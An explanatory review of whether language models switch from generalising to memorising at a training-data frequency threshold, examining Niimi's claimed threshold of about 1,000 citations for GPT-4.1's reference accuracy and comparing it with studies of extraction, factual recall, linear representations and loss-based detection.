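# Frequency of occurrence and the threshold between generalisation and memorisation in language models

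## What is counted, and what memorising and generalising mean here

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a corpus, a collection of books, web pages and other writing that can run to trillions of words, and it can then answer questions about much of what the corpus contained. Its accuracy depends partly on how often the subject appears in the corpus. The model tends to reproduce frequently repeated facts and passages accurately, some of them almost word for word, but for rare ones it often produces something that only sounds right. Some researchers report a threshold, a number of appearances in the corpus at which the model's behaviour changes abruptly. Others find that accuracy rises gradually.

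Academic references show the contrast well because each part can be checked. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of twenty topics in computer science and checked all 100 answers by hand. For the Swin Transformer paper, a landmark in image recognition, the model gave the eight authors, title, conference and page numbers correctly. For Mega, a far less cited paper on the design of neural networks, it gave the right title and first author but made up the co-authors, venue and page numbers. Another answer cited "Self-Attention for Raw Numerical Tabular Data", a paper that does not exist. Of the 100 references, 15 were right, 68 partly wrong and 17 wholly invented. Niimi estimates that the model reproduces references nearly verbatim once a paper has roughly 1,000 citations.

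### Learning by predicting the next token

Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next in the corpus, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that token slightly more probable. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, give the example of a model trained on fairy tales, for which "time" is probably the most likely token after "once upon a". To generate text, the software picks a token, adds it to the prompt and repeats. Always picking the most likely token is called greedy decoding, and it gives the same continuation each time for the same prompt.

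Training does not distinguish general patterns of English from the wording of a single document. The model learns both through the same small adjustments to its weights, and patterns or wording that recur lead to more adjustments.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked the effect of each repetition. They resumed the training of OLMo, a model with public training data, and inserted passages about invented people and events ten times each, 100 training steps apart. The probability of the correct words rose sharply after every insertion, then fell as training continued on other text. The model keeps the sum of these gains minus the losses between them, and Chang and colleagues propose this as the reason models do badly on rare facts.

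### What a count can count

An item's frequency of occurrence, or count, is how many times it appears in the training data. The count depends on what qualifies as another appearance of the same item.

The simplest count is of exact copies. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) searched The Pile, a public corpus of about 800 gigabytes, for token sequences that recur exactly, and grouped them by number of copies, from 2 to about 900. They drew 1,000 sequences from each group because a plain random sample would have contained almost no highly repeated ones. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) set the counts in advance by inserting passages, biographies and test questions into corpora 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, then training their own models on them. The same number of copies led to less memorisation in a corpus of 500 billion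 tokens than in one of 100 billion, so counts can't be compared across models without also knowing the size of each corpus.

Exact counting also misses copies with small changes. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) trained a model on books containing 100-token sequences that each appeared ten times, then measured how well a statistical test could tell those sequences from unseen ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test scored 0.90 when the ten copies were exact, 0.87 when each copy had four tokens altered, and 0.59 when there was only one copy. So near-copies count for almost as much as exact ones. Almost 30% of the duplicated sequences in The Pile have at least one near-copy that differs by four tokens or fewer, and a tenth have as many near-copies as exact copies, so an exact search finds only half of their copies.

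Facts are harder to count because they have no fixed wording. *From Data to Knowledge (2025)* counts a fact each time both of its names appear in one sentence. Any sentence that mentions the Boeing 747 and Boeing Commercial Airplanes therefore adds one to the count for the fact that the company makes the aircraft, whatever else the sentence is about. According to *LMEnt (2025)*, other studies have counted relevant documents, co-occurring terms or short word sequences. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) found that the name used in a question also matters. The open model Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but called him an actor when asked about him under his pseudonym, Jack Back. Accuracy rose with both the count of the name in the question and the total count of the person or thing under all its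 names, so neither count alone measures the fact's frequency.

An exposure is one occasion in training when the model processes an item. A biography that appears once in a corpus has a count of one, but if training passes over the corpus three times, it has three exposures. Exposures accumulate during training, so *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison (2026)* counts names up to each saved snapshot of the model. In its tally of 215 countries and territories in one OLMo model's corpus, a few names, such as the United States and France, appear very often and most of the others far less, as is typical of natural text.

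When a developer keeps its training data secret, as OpenAI does for GPT-4.1, researchers use a proxy for frequency. Niimi uses the citation count, reasoning that a much-cited paper also appears in many reference lists, blog posts and course pages. That is plausible, but nobody outside the company can work out how many occurrences in the training data a given number of citations corresponds to.

### Reproducing a passage and recalling a fact

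Memorisation, in the broad sense, means that the model holds information about a particular training item that it could not have inferred from the rest of the data. Researchers cannot determine this from the weights alone, so they test for it.

The standard extraction test comes from Carlini and colleagues. They split a sequence from the training data into a prefix and a 50-token suffix, give the model the prefix, and let it continue by greedy decoding. The test succeeds only if the next 50 tokens match the suffix exactly. To take a shorter example, if the corpus contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model, given the first four words, continues with that number, the number is extractable with four words of context. Fifty tokens came to about 25 words in their corpus. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, puts the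 figure at roughly 37 words and calls 50 tokens the field's minimum. Shorter matches are weak evidence of memorisation, because a five-word run such as "two cups on the table" might come from any competent writer of English.

A model can sometimes guess even a 50-token sequence. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had not trained on The Pile, and it completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, against 40% for a model of similar size that had. Careful studies therefore compare results with matched controls, which are texts of the same source, length and style known to be absent from the training data. Longer prompts also increase the measured rate. The largest model Carlini and colleagues tested reproduced 33% of the sequences after a 50-token prefix and 65% after 450 tokens. Cooper distinguishes memorisation, which is a property of the model,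 from extraction, which is a property of its outputs. A failed extraction test therefore does not show that the model stored nothing.

The exact test also excludes near-verbatim reproduction, where the output differs from the original wording in only a few small ways. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the *New York Times* set GPT-4's output beside one of its articles on the taxi trade, and Cooper and Grimmelmann print the pair. The output follows the article closely over several paragraphs, but has "yellow cabs" where the newspaper has "signature yellow cabs", and skips a passage further on. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) defines near-verbatim matching with a measure of difference *d* and a tolerance *ε*. An output *y* matches a passage *s* if *d*(*y*, *s*) ≤ *ε*, so setting *ε* to zero gives the exact test. Researchers have to choose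 *ε*, and a larger value lets passages pass the test at lower frequencies.

Tests of factual recall accept an answer in any words, but they ask questions that need not resemble the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed that a model can reproduce its training text and still fail such questions. They invented 100,000 people, drew their birthdays, universities and employers largely at random, and trained a model on one short biography of each. The model predicted the first token of each detail in the biographies correctly more than 99% of the time. They then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half, where it got 9.7% right. More repetition did not help, even at 1,350 exposures per biography with a larger model. Training on five biographies per person, in different wordings and orders, raised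 the score to 96.6%.

Allen-Zhu and Li traced the failure to where the model had stored the facts. With one fixed biography per person, a simple classifier reading the model's internal state could not identify a person's employer until just before the employer's name appeared, because the model had tied the employer to the preceding sentences. With varied biographies, the classifier could identify the employer from the model's internal state at the person's name.

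The same split appears in much larger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It classed a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it, and as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, in two phrasings and from both directions. A model may say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning before they answered. Popular and obscure facts differed by a few percentage points on encoding but often by more than 25 on recall, so how much frequency seems to matter depends heavily on the test.

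### Two senses of generalisation

Generalisation means producing or using something by applying patterns learned across many items, and it covers two abilities that are easy to run together.

One kind of generalising is composing a plausible answer. In the earlier paper *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for articles on a method of customer analysis. It returned a reference to a paper that does not exist, combining the surnames of real marketing researchers, a real journal, the opening of a real title and made-up numbers. The same ability is useful when the task calls for something new. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of a generated picture of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, which copies no existing image.

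The other ability is using a stored fact flexibly. Chang and colleagues tested it by measuring the probability the model gave to the last words of three kinds of sentence: one copied from an invented passage, a paraphrase of it, and one that could be completed only by combining several sentences from the passage. Each exposure to a passage raised all three probabilities, most for the exact wording and least for the combination. When the inserted passages varied in wording, the gap between the exact sentence and the paraphrase almost disappeared.

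A claim that generalisation gives way to memorisation at some frequency makes sense for composing a reference, since a model that can reproduce the reference no longer has to guess. It does not apply to flexible use of a fact, which requires the model to have stored the fact first.

### Four shapes a frequency curve can take

Let *n* be the frequency of an item and *S*(*n*) the score at that frequency, such as the share of passages that pass the extraction test.

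The simplest shape is a step, in which *S* is low for every *n* below some value *n*\* and high from *n*\* upwards. A step has a threshold in the full sense, and *n*\* describes the shape almost completely.

A log-linear curve has the form *S*(*n*) = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *n*. Each tenfold increase in frequency adds the same amount, so with *b* = 0.2, going from 10 copies to 100 adds 20 percentage points, as does going from 100 to 1,000. Carlini and colleagues found this shape between 2 and 900 copies. The curve has no threshold, but a share cannot exceed 100%, so it must eventually flatten, and the saturation point where it bends is easily mistaken for a threshold.

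Under a power law, *S*(*n*) = *c n*^α, each doubling of the frequency multiplies the score by the same factor, 2^α. No frequency is special here either, though when α is greater than 1 the curve on ordinary axes lies near zero for a long way and then seems to take off. (The power law that Chang and colleagues report describes how fast facts fade over training steps, which is a different relation.)

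The logistic curve is the hard case. It is S-shaped, and with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1 it can be written

*S*(*n*) = 1 / (1 + (*n*₀/*n*)^*k*).

The score is one half at the inflection point, *n* = *n*₀, and *k* sets the steepness. The score reaches 10% at *n*₀ · 9^(−1/*k*) and 90% at *n*₀ · 9^(1/*k*). The transition width is the ratio of the second frequency to the first, 81^(1/*k*). If the inflection point is 100 copies and *k* is 10, the score rises from 10% to 90% between about 80 and 125 copies, which is a threshold for most purposes. If *k* is 1, the same rise happens between about 11 and 900 copies, and calling 100 the threshold would be misleading, although the inflection point is the same. A logistic curve fitted to rising data will usually have an inflection point whether or not the change is abrupt. Niimi fitted both a log-linear and a logistic curve to the same 81 references,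 and both fits were statistically significant.

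## The claim of a threshold near 1,000 citations in GPT-4.1

Junichiro Niimi of Meijo University reported the threshold in two papers based on the 100 references from GPT-4.1. The first, from October 2025, concludes that there is "a threshold where generalization shifts into memorization". The second, from November 2025, examines the separate parts of a reference. Niimi later revised the second paper to treat memorisation as a matter of degree. The design and main numbers barely changed, so the revision differs mostly in how Niimi interprets the results.

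### Design of the experiment

Niimi used the same prompt for every topic, including transformers, diffusion models and LoRA (a way of adapting a trained model with little compute). The prompt asked for "recent academic papers" as structured data, with fields for authors, year, title, journal, volume, number and pages, and included a sample entry dated 2023. The model could leave a field blank if unsure but could not add any explanation, which Niimi argues in effect stopped it from answering that it did not know. The model had no web access, and its knowledge ended in June 2024.

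Niimi looked up each reference in Google Scholar and judged whether the paper was real mainly by its title. A match in authors or journal alone was not enough. A fully correct reference scored 2, a partly wrong one 1 and an invented one 0. The citation counts also came from Google Scholar, as of October 2025.

For a finer measure Niimi used Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If **g** is the vector for the generated reference and **r** the vector for the real one, their cosine similarity is

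sim = (**g** · **r**) / (|**g**| |**r**|),

which equals 1 for identical texts. The correct Swin Transformer reference scored 0.995 and the partly invented Mega reference 0.798, so a reference can be wrong in most of its fields and still sit in the upper part of the scale.

### Results

The simplest comparison splits the references at the median of 818 citations. The upper group averaged 1.245 on the 0–2 score and the lower group 0.725, a large and statistically significant difference. Part of this difference arises because the lower group includes invented references. The averages fit groups of 49 and 51 references, which make up all 100, so the 17 invented references must be among them. Invented papers have no citations, so they all fell into the lower group, where each scored zero. Without them, the lower group would average about 1.09, and the gap would shrink from 0.52 points to about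 0.16.

GPT-4.1's accuracy also differed by topic. It was high for vision transformers and diffusion models, and low for LoRA and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Niimi attributes this difference to how often each topic appears in the training data.

The main evidence is the relation between citations and similarity among the real papers. Across 81 references, two fewer than the 83 that the final tally implies, the correlation between the logarithm of the citation count and the similarity was 0.75, so a straight line accounts for 56% of the variation. On the scatter plot, similarity clusters near 1 once the logarithm passes about 7. Niimi uses natural logarithms, so 7 corresponds to about 1,100 citations, which is where the threshold of roughly 1,000 comes from.

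Niimi then rescaled the similarities to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a logistic curve, with an intercept of −2.360 and a slope of 0.523. The curve reaches one half where the logarithm equals 2.360/0.523, or about 4.5, which corresponds to 91 citations. The October paper rounds the logarithm to 5 and gives the inflection point as roughly 100 citations, while the later paper gives about 90. The later paper also gives a saturation point of 1,248 citations.

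Niimi takes the inflection point to mark the change from generalisation to memorisation. Carlini and colleagues found that longer prompts bring out more memorised text. Niimi's prompt contained only the name of a topic, but GPT-4.1 still produced some references perfectly, so enough repetition can apparently make up for a lack of context.

### Titles first, venues last

The later paper checks seven fields in each of the 68 partly wrong references. The number of correct fields rose with the citation count (rank correlation 0.667). Accuracy on the title and the first author correlated most strongly with citations (0.602 and 0.504), and Niimi concludes that the model learns these two earliest. Co-authors and venues became reliable only beyond about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers stayed unreliable even for famous papers, and accuracy on the year had no significant relation to citations.

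Niimi attributes the differences between fields to how often each one appears. People mention a paper's title and first author in citations, acknowledgements and web discussions, but usually give the venue and page numbers only in reference lists. The title of a paper with 1,000 citations may therefore be repeated often while its page range is rarely repeated. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, note the same order: in earlier studies the title is consistently the most accurate field, and numbers are error-prone in every model.

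But two features of the design affect this ordering. Niimi decided whether a paper existed mainly by its title, which favours titles, because a reference with the right authors and venue but the wrong title would probably have counted as invented and dropped out of the analysis. The prompt may also explain the result for years, since it asked for recent papers and showed 2023 as the sample year. In all four errors that Niimi prints for papers with more than 2,000 citations, GPT-4.1 gave the year as 2023, when the true years were 2020, 2020, 2021 and 2022. Niimi concludes that the model hardly learns years, but GPT-4.1 may have copied the sample year or given a recent one to fit the request.

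The field results led Niimi to change the account. The October paper describes two states, with the model composing references below the threshold and reproducing them above it. In the revised second paper, a reference can lie anywhere between the two, and its fields become reliable at different citation counts. Niimi still calls the inflection and saturation points along this range "thresholds", and keeps a sentence in which "probabilistic synthesis collapses into deterministic reproduction". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because if the title becomes reliable long before the venue, no single frequency separates a composed reference from a memorised one.

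### The width of the transition

The fitted curve itself gives a way to check whether the change is abrupt. For a paper with *c* citations it is

*S*(*c*) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.360 − 0.523 ln *c*)).

The logistic curve of the previous section has an inflection point of 91 citations and a steepness *k* of 0.523. It reaches 10% where ln *c* = (2.360 − 2.197)/0.523 = 0.31, or about 1.4 citations, and 90% where ln *c* = (2.360 + 2.197)/0.523 = 8.71, or about 6,100 citations. The transition width, the ratio of these two counts, is therefore about 4,500.

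| Citations | Fitted score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 100 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 92% |

The score rises by 27 points from 10 citations to 100, and by another 27 from 100 to 1,000. Over that range the curve is practically log-linear, with no distinct change at 91 citations. It also doesn't level off at 1,248 citations, where the fitted score is 80%.

The slope is uncertain because the sample is small. Niimi's p-value for the slope (*p* = 0.003) implies a standard error of about 0.18, so the data are compatible with slopes up to roughly 0.87. Even at that slope, the curve would rise from 10% to 90% only over a 160-fold increase in citations.

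### Saturation at 1,248 citations

The saturation point of 1,248 citations is the citation count of one paper, *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*, and does not come from the fitted curve. The paper's reference scored 0.996, and it was the least cited paper in the sample whose reference GPT-4.1 reproduced almost perfectly.

The lowest citation count among the papers the model got right, 1,248, is a poor estimate of a threshold. A larger sample can lower it but never raise it, because the added papers may include a less cited one that the model happens to get right. With five more topics, the minimum might have been 700. It also depends only on the successes, so it would stay the same however many papers with more than 1,248 citations the model got wrong.

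There were such failures, including one at nearly ten times the supposed saturation point and another at almost sixteen times. The first was the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, which had 12,218 citations. GPT-4.1 got the title and first author right but the volume and pages wrong, and placed the paper in a 2023 journal volume although it appeared in the proceedings of a 2020 conference. The second was a 2020 article on generative adversarial networks, a method for generating images, with 19,612 citations. GPT-4.1 got the journal and the listed authors right, but changed the title to "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" and made up the year, issue and pages.

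Niimi attributes errors like these to interference between similar papers. Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014, and other researchers have written well-known surveys with nearly the same title. Niimi compares the effect to Hopfield networks, an early mathematical model of memory in which similar stored patterns can merge into a blend that matches none of them. This explanation is plausible, but it means that whether the model can reproduce a paper depends on the number of similar papers as well as the paper's own frequency. The prompt may also have contributed to the errors, since it asked for recent papers with a journal and volume number, and in both cases the model supplied a recent date and a journal.

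The hand-checked scores point the same way. Even in the more heavily cited half, the 49 references averaged 1.245 and none was invented, which means that 12 were fully correct and 37, about three in four, contained at least one error. "Almost verbatim" fairly describes the similarity scores, which a wrong page number barely lowers, but most of these references would need correcting.

The rescaling affects the inflection point as well. Niimi used min-max scaling, which sets the lowest similarity in the sample to 0 and the highest to 1:

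sim′ = (sim − min) / (max − min).

The inflection point is therefore the citation count at which a reference's similarity score is halfway between the worst and the best in this sample, so the value of 91 citations depends partly on the worst reference. If the worst similarity was 0.6 and the best 1.0, halfway is 0.8, about the score of the faulty Mega reference. If one more reference had scored 0.4, halfway would have dropped to 0.7 and the inflection point would have moved to a lower citation count, even though GPT-4.1 was no better at recalling anything.

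### Papers that the model chose

Niimi tested GPT-4.1 on papers that the model itself had picked, and models tend to pick famous ones. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. Real references recurred across runs far more often than invented ones, and the most frequent were landmark papers such as U-Net, which describes a network for analysing medical images.

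A little-cited paper therefore enters Niimi's sample only if the model could name it. The many papers with ten citations that GPT-4.1 could not have named are missing, so the measured accuracy at ten citations is too high. Leaving out the invented references has a similar effect, because some may be failed attempts at real but obscure papers. With no real paper to match, they have no citation count and cannot be plotted. Both kinds of selection raise the lower end of the curve and make it look flatter, so the true transition could be steeper than the calculation above suggests, with its midpoint at a higher citation count.

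Choosing the papers first avoids this problem. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) drew 9,108 papers from a random sample of the scientific literature, taking up to 100 for each combination of eight disciplines and thirteen citation bands. They gave three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) each paper's title and year and asked for its authors. The table shows the share of names in the answers that did not belong to the paper, averaged over the three models.

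| Citations | Wrong names |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 98% |
| 33–64 | 93% |
| 129–256 | 86% |
| 257–512 | 80% |
| 513–1,024 | 70% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 58% |
| 2,049–4,096 | 48% |
| 4,097 and over | 24% |

The share of wrong names falls by 9 points into the 513–1,024 band, 12 points on crossing 1,000 and 10 points in the next step. The drop into the last band is larger, but that band is open-ended and includes papers with tens of thousands of citations. Just above 1,000 citations, more than half of the names were still wrong. These results come from different models and a narrower task than Niimi's, but if models generally switched to near-verbatim recall at 1,000 citations, some sign of it should appear in these results.

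Zhong and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for the paper's discipline, publication year, title length and number of authors. Each doubling of the citation count cut the odds of an error by 34–36%. Going from 90% errors to 10% means cutting the odds by a factor of 81, which at that rate takes about ten doublings, or roughly 1,200 times as many citations. Niimi's slope implies a cut of about 30% per doubling. The two studies' scores differ too much for an exact comparison, but both show a gradual change, and Zhong and colleagues' curve, which does not have the selection problem, is only a little steeper.

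Zhong and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o had stored anything about the authors it failed to name. They asked it to pick the true author list from among three lists taken from other papers in the same field. Even for papers with at most two citations, its accuracy was 79%, on a scale where guessing scores zero. They conclude that most of the failures are failures of retrieval. Some of the success may have come from general knowledge of who works on what, because accuracy dropped when the false list contained a real collaborator of the first author, although it stayed well above chance. Either way, the results suggest that GPT-4o has more than general patterns to go on for papers below Niimi's threshold.

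### Citations as a proxy for frequency

A threshold in citations matters here only if citations track the number of times a paper appears in the training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this for GPT-4.1, but Zhong and colleagues checked it on public data. They searched the 6.1-trillion-token corpus associated with the open model OLMo 2 for places where a paper's title and first author occur together. The average count rose with citations, from 0.02 for papers with at most two citations to 661 for those with more than 4,096.

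In every band up to 4,096 citations, the search found no match for at least half of the papers. Much of this is due to the method, because when Zhong and colleagues capitalised the titles differently, the average count in the top band fell from 661 to 18. The relation between the bands also varied from one sample of papers to another. Between papers with 65–128 citations and those with 1,025–2,048, a 16-fold difference in citations, the average count rose 46-fold in one sample and 14-fold in another. Counting web search results worked no better. For example, a search for "Is this tragic or comic", a paper with no citations, returned 49.3 million hits.

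The relation between citations and occurrences affects the shape of the curve as well as its position. If occurrences grow as a power δ of citations, a transition that spans a factor *W* in citations spans a factor *W*^δ in occurrences. With δ = 0.5, Niimi's factor of 4,500 becomes 67, which is still wide. With δ above 1, it becomes larger than 4,500. Noise in the proxy also flattens the curve. If GPT-4.1 switched to near-verbatim recall at exactly 200 occurrences, some papers with 500 citations would be above that threshold and some below, so the average accuracy at 500 citations would lie between the levels on either side of the threshold. A gradual curve in citations is therefore compatible with a sharp one in occurrences, but evidence for a sharp one would have to come from elsewhere.

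Papers also continue to gain citations after a model's training ends. Niimi collected the counts in October 2025, sixteen months after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff. The extra citations make little difference for an old paper, but a 2023 paper in a fast-moving field may have gained most of its citations in that time, none of which could have affected the model. Such a paper appears too far to the right on the graph. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own data.

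### The age of a paper

Older papers tend to have more citations because they have had more time to collect them. If models do worse on recent papers for any reason, citation count will correlate with accuracy even if it has no effect of its own. Niimi partly acknowledges this, noting that models struggle in areas with "shorter publication histories". LoRA and retrieval-augmented generation, two of the weaker topics, are also among the newest.

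Xu and colleagues found that the accuracy of generated references depends strongly on their date. They sorted about 332,000 references by the year printed on them and checked whether each title existed. Of the references dated 2000, 27.61% were invented, and the share climbed steadily to 98.75% for those dated 2025. The 13 models came out between December 2024 and September 2025 and could have seen few papers from 2025, if any, which explains the last figure more easily than the rise over the preceding two decades.

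However, models also make up the years on invented references, so these figures depend partly on which years they make up and do not measure how well they recall papers of a given age. If a model favours recent dates when it has nothing to recall, as GPT-4.1 seems to have done with 2023, the share of invented references will be high in recent years whatever the effect of age.

Real papers of known date are a better test, and the regression by Zhong and colleagues supports Niimi's case because the effect of citations remained when publication year was held constant. Age is therefore unlikely to account for the whole correlation, at least for papers published up to 2019, where their sample ends. Niimi's prompt asked for recent papers, for which the effects of age and citations remain hard to separate. Rao and Callison-Burch had the same difficulty with models that can search the web. Accuracy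 across the fields of a reference was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for the most cited papers of 2010–2022, but the recent papers also had almost no citations.

### Limits that Niimi acknowledges

Niimi acknowledges much of this in the later paper, noting that the thresholds may differ in models with other architectures, training data or sizes, and that 100 references from a single model are few. The sample was small because each reference had to be checked by hand. The study covers only computer science and only English, and other disciplines cite differently. The citation counts come from a single date. Niimi also notes that real users often ask for something more specific, such as peer-reviewed journal articles from certain years, which a model may be unable to supply from memory.

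Niimi defends the small sample by pointing out that the effects are large and statistically significant. This supports a link between citations and accuracy, which the larger study by Zhong and colleagues also found, but not a threshold, since a smooth rise would produce equally large effects. Niimi also cites a follow-up of 1,000 references, *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026), which asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for papers on computer-science topics, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Both models still invented references. Niimi leaves comparing thresholds between models to future work, but there is reason to expect them to differ, since *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models correctly recall less-cited papers.

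## Other studies that report a threshold

Niimi had to use citations as a proxy for frequency. Researchers who study open models can count occurrences in the training corpus, and several of them also report a frequency threshold. They count different things, though, and only one of the four studies below tests whether a model reproduces an item exactly as it appeared in the training data.

### One matrix for many facts

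Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied how models handle a whole relation, such as the one between countries and their capitals. As a model processes a prompt, it represents each token as a vector, which every layer of the network updates. To complete "The capital of France is", the model has to get from a vector for "France" to one that makes "Paris" the most probable next token. It could do this in a different way for every country. For some relations, though, a single formula approximates the step for all subjects:

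**o** ≈ *βW***s** + **b**

Here **s** is the vector for the subject (France) and **o** is the vector that determines the answer (Paris). The matrix *W*, the vector **b** and the scaling factor *β* are the same for every country. A relation that fits such a formula has a linear representation in the model.

To test whether a linear formula can reproduce a model's answers for a relation, researchers estimate *W* and **b** from a few subjects and measure how often the formula agrees with the model. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) did this for the open model OLMo 3 7B, using eight subjects for each relation. The formula agreed with the model 87.5% of the time for capitals but only 7.5% of the time for people's fathers.

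Merullo and colleagues linked such differences to frequency. For each relation, they counted how often each subject occurs with its object in the training data, and averaged over all the pairs. The models consistently had a linear representation of a relation when this average was above about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters) and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. It did not matter when in training a model reached the threshold. Even in snapshots from very early in training, relations above it were very likely to have a robust linear representation. Some relations below the threshold had one too, so the threshold is the point above which linear representations become dependable.

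Shared structure appears at this threshold, which is nearly the opposite of what Niimi describes. The same matrix works for France, Japan and Peru, whereas a model that stored each capital as a separate string of text would not be expected to fit a common formula. The model must still store the individual facts, because the vector for France has to contain something that leads to Paris.

Rohweder and colleagues tested the formula for capitals on 22 countries whose capital is not the largest city, and it gave the correct capital for 12. They then replaced the part that depends on the country, *βW***s**, with the same part from the formula for largest cities. The modified formula still gave 12 correct capitals, but **b** alone gave none. This suggests that the country's vector holds facts about its cities in general, while **b** selects the kind of fact that the prompt asks for.

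Frequency only partly explains why some relations fit the formula. Across 28 relations, Rohweder and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.46 between co-occurrence and how often the formula agreed with the model. The frequency of the objects alone had a higher correlation, 0.57. The best predictor, at 0.74, was how highly the model's own answer for the relation, correct or not, ranked among its likely outputs for the subject in general. The researchers estimated those outputs with the neutral prompt "X is known for", which does not mention the relation. They conclude that a relation has a linear representation when the subject readily evokes the answer. Frequent co-occurrence may be one cause of this.

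These correlations do not refute the threshold, since a step in the data would also produce a moderate correlation. The two studies also used different scores. Merullo and colleagues based their threshold on whether editing the subject's vector with the formula changes the model's answer as intended, which is a stricter test than agreement.

The threshold applies to averages, which are a poor guide to any single fact. If one pair in a relation with twenty pairs co-occurs 20,000 times and the others never do, the average is 1,000. The link with frequency is looser for single facts, as *LMEnt* shows for a one-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia and tested every 20,000 steps. The model learned frequent facts more readily overall, but it also forgot 5.2% of the facts whose two names had occurred together more than 1,000 times, and learned 8% of those whose names had done so ten times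 or fewer. Facts about countries and facts about religions also showed their largest gains at different stages of training.

### Telling whether a model has seen a sentence

Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted exact copies, as Carlini and colleagues did, but looked for a weaker effect than extraction. The test uses a model's loss on a sentence of *T* tokens,

loss = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(token | preceding tokens),

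which is low when the model gives each token a high probability. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so an unusually low loss may be a sign that the corpus contained the sentence.

The sentences were 10 to 16 words long and came from the middle of six novels, including *Pride and Prejudice* and *Moby Dick*. A public index gave the exact number of times each sentence appears in the corpus of the open model OLMo-2. For most of the controls, Nik Khah changed one word of a sentence, such as "house" to "cottage", and kept the new version only if the corpus did not contain it. The table shows how well the loss of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 separated real sentences from controls, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

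| Sentences | Copies in the corpus | Score |
|---|---|---|
| From the middle of a novel | 1–9 | 0.66 |
| From the middle of a novel | 10–99 | 0.59 |
| From the middle of a novel | 100–999 | 0.57 |
| Famous lines | median of 1,192 | 0.83 |

Between 1 and 999 copies, the score changes by no more than the margin of error, and in the wrong direction. Nik Khah concludes that exposure becomes detectable from the loss somewhere around the low thousands of copies.

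The evidence above 1,000 copies consists of twelve lines, including the openings of well-known novels and lines from *Hamlet* and the Gettysburg Address. The 95% confidence interval for their score runs from 0.65 to 0.98. Famous lines also differ from ordinary sentences in ways that a count of exact copies doesn't capture, because people quote them in part, misquote them and discuss them. The score depends on the controls too, and rose from 0.83 to 0.94 when Nik Khah compared the same twelve lines, using the same model, with plain modern sentences written for the study.

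To separate exposure from the qualities of the sentence itself, Nik Khah ran each sentence through two models of similar size from different families, OLMo-2 and Pythia. Their developers trained them on different corpora, so the same sentence can be common in one and rare in the other. A typical sentence from *Moby Dick* had about a hundred copies in OLMo-2's corpus and about ten in Pythia's. If exposure leaves a trace, the difference between the two losses,

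loss(OLMo-2) − loss(Pythia),

should fall as the difference between the logarithms of the two counts rises. Length, style and difficulty are the same on both sides, so they largely cancel out.

Across 747 sentences, the rank correlation was −0.08 for the pair of models with about 7 billion parameters, and −0.07 for the pair with 12 and 13 billion. The first is statistically significant and the second falls just short, but each accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Nik Khah compared each sentence only with others from the same novel. This mattered because the medians of the six novels gave a correlation of −0.94 for the smaller pair, which could reflect one family of models being better at predicting Melville's prose rather than memorisation.

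The method does not work for the famous lines because they are common in both corpora. All twelve were more common in OLMo-2's corpus, and the ratio between their two counts varied only about sixfold, compared with 27-fold for the ordinary sentences. Exposure can therefore be separated from fame only at counts where its effect is tiny, and these data don't show how much of the large effect at other counts comes from the number of copies.

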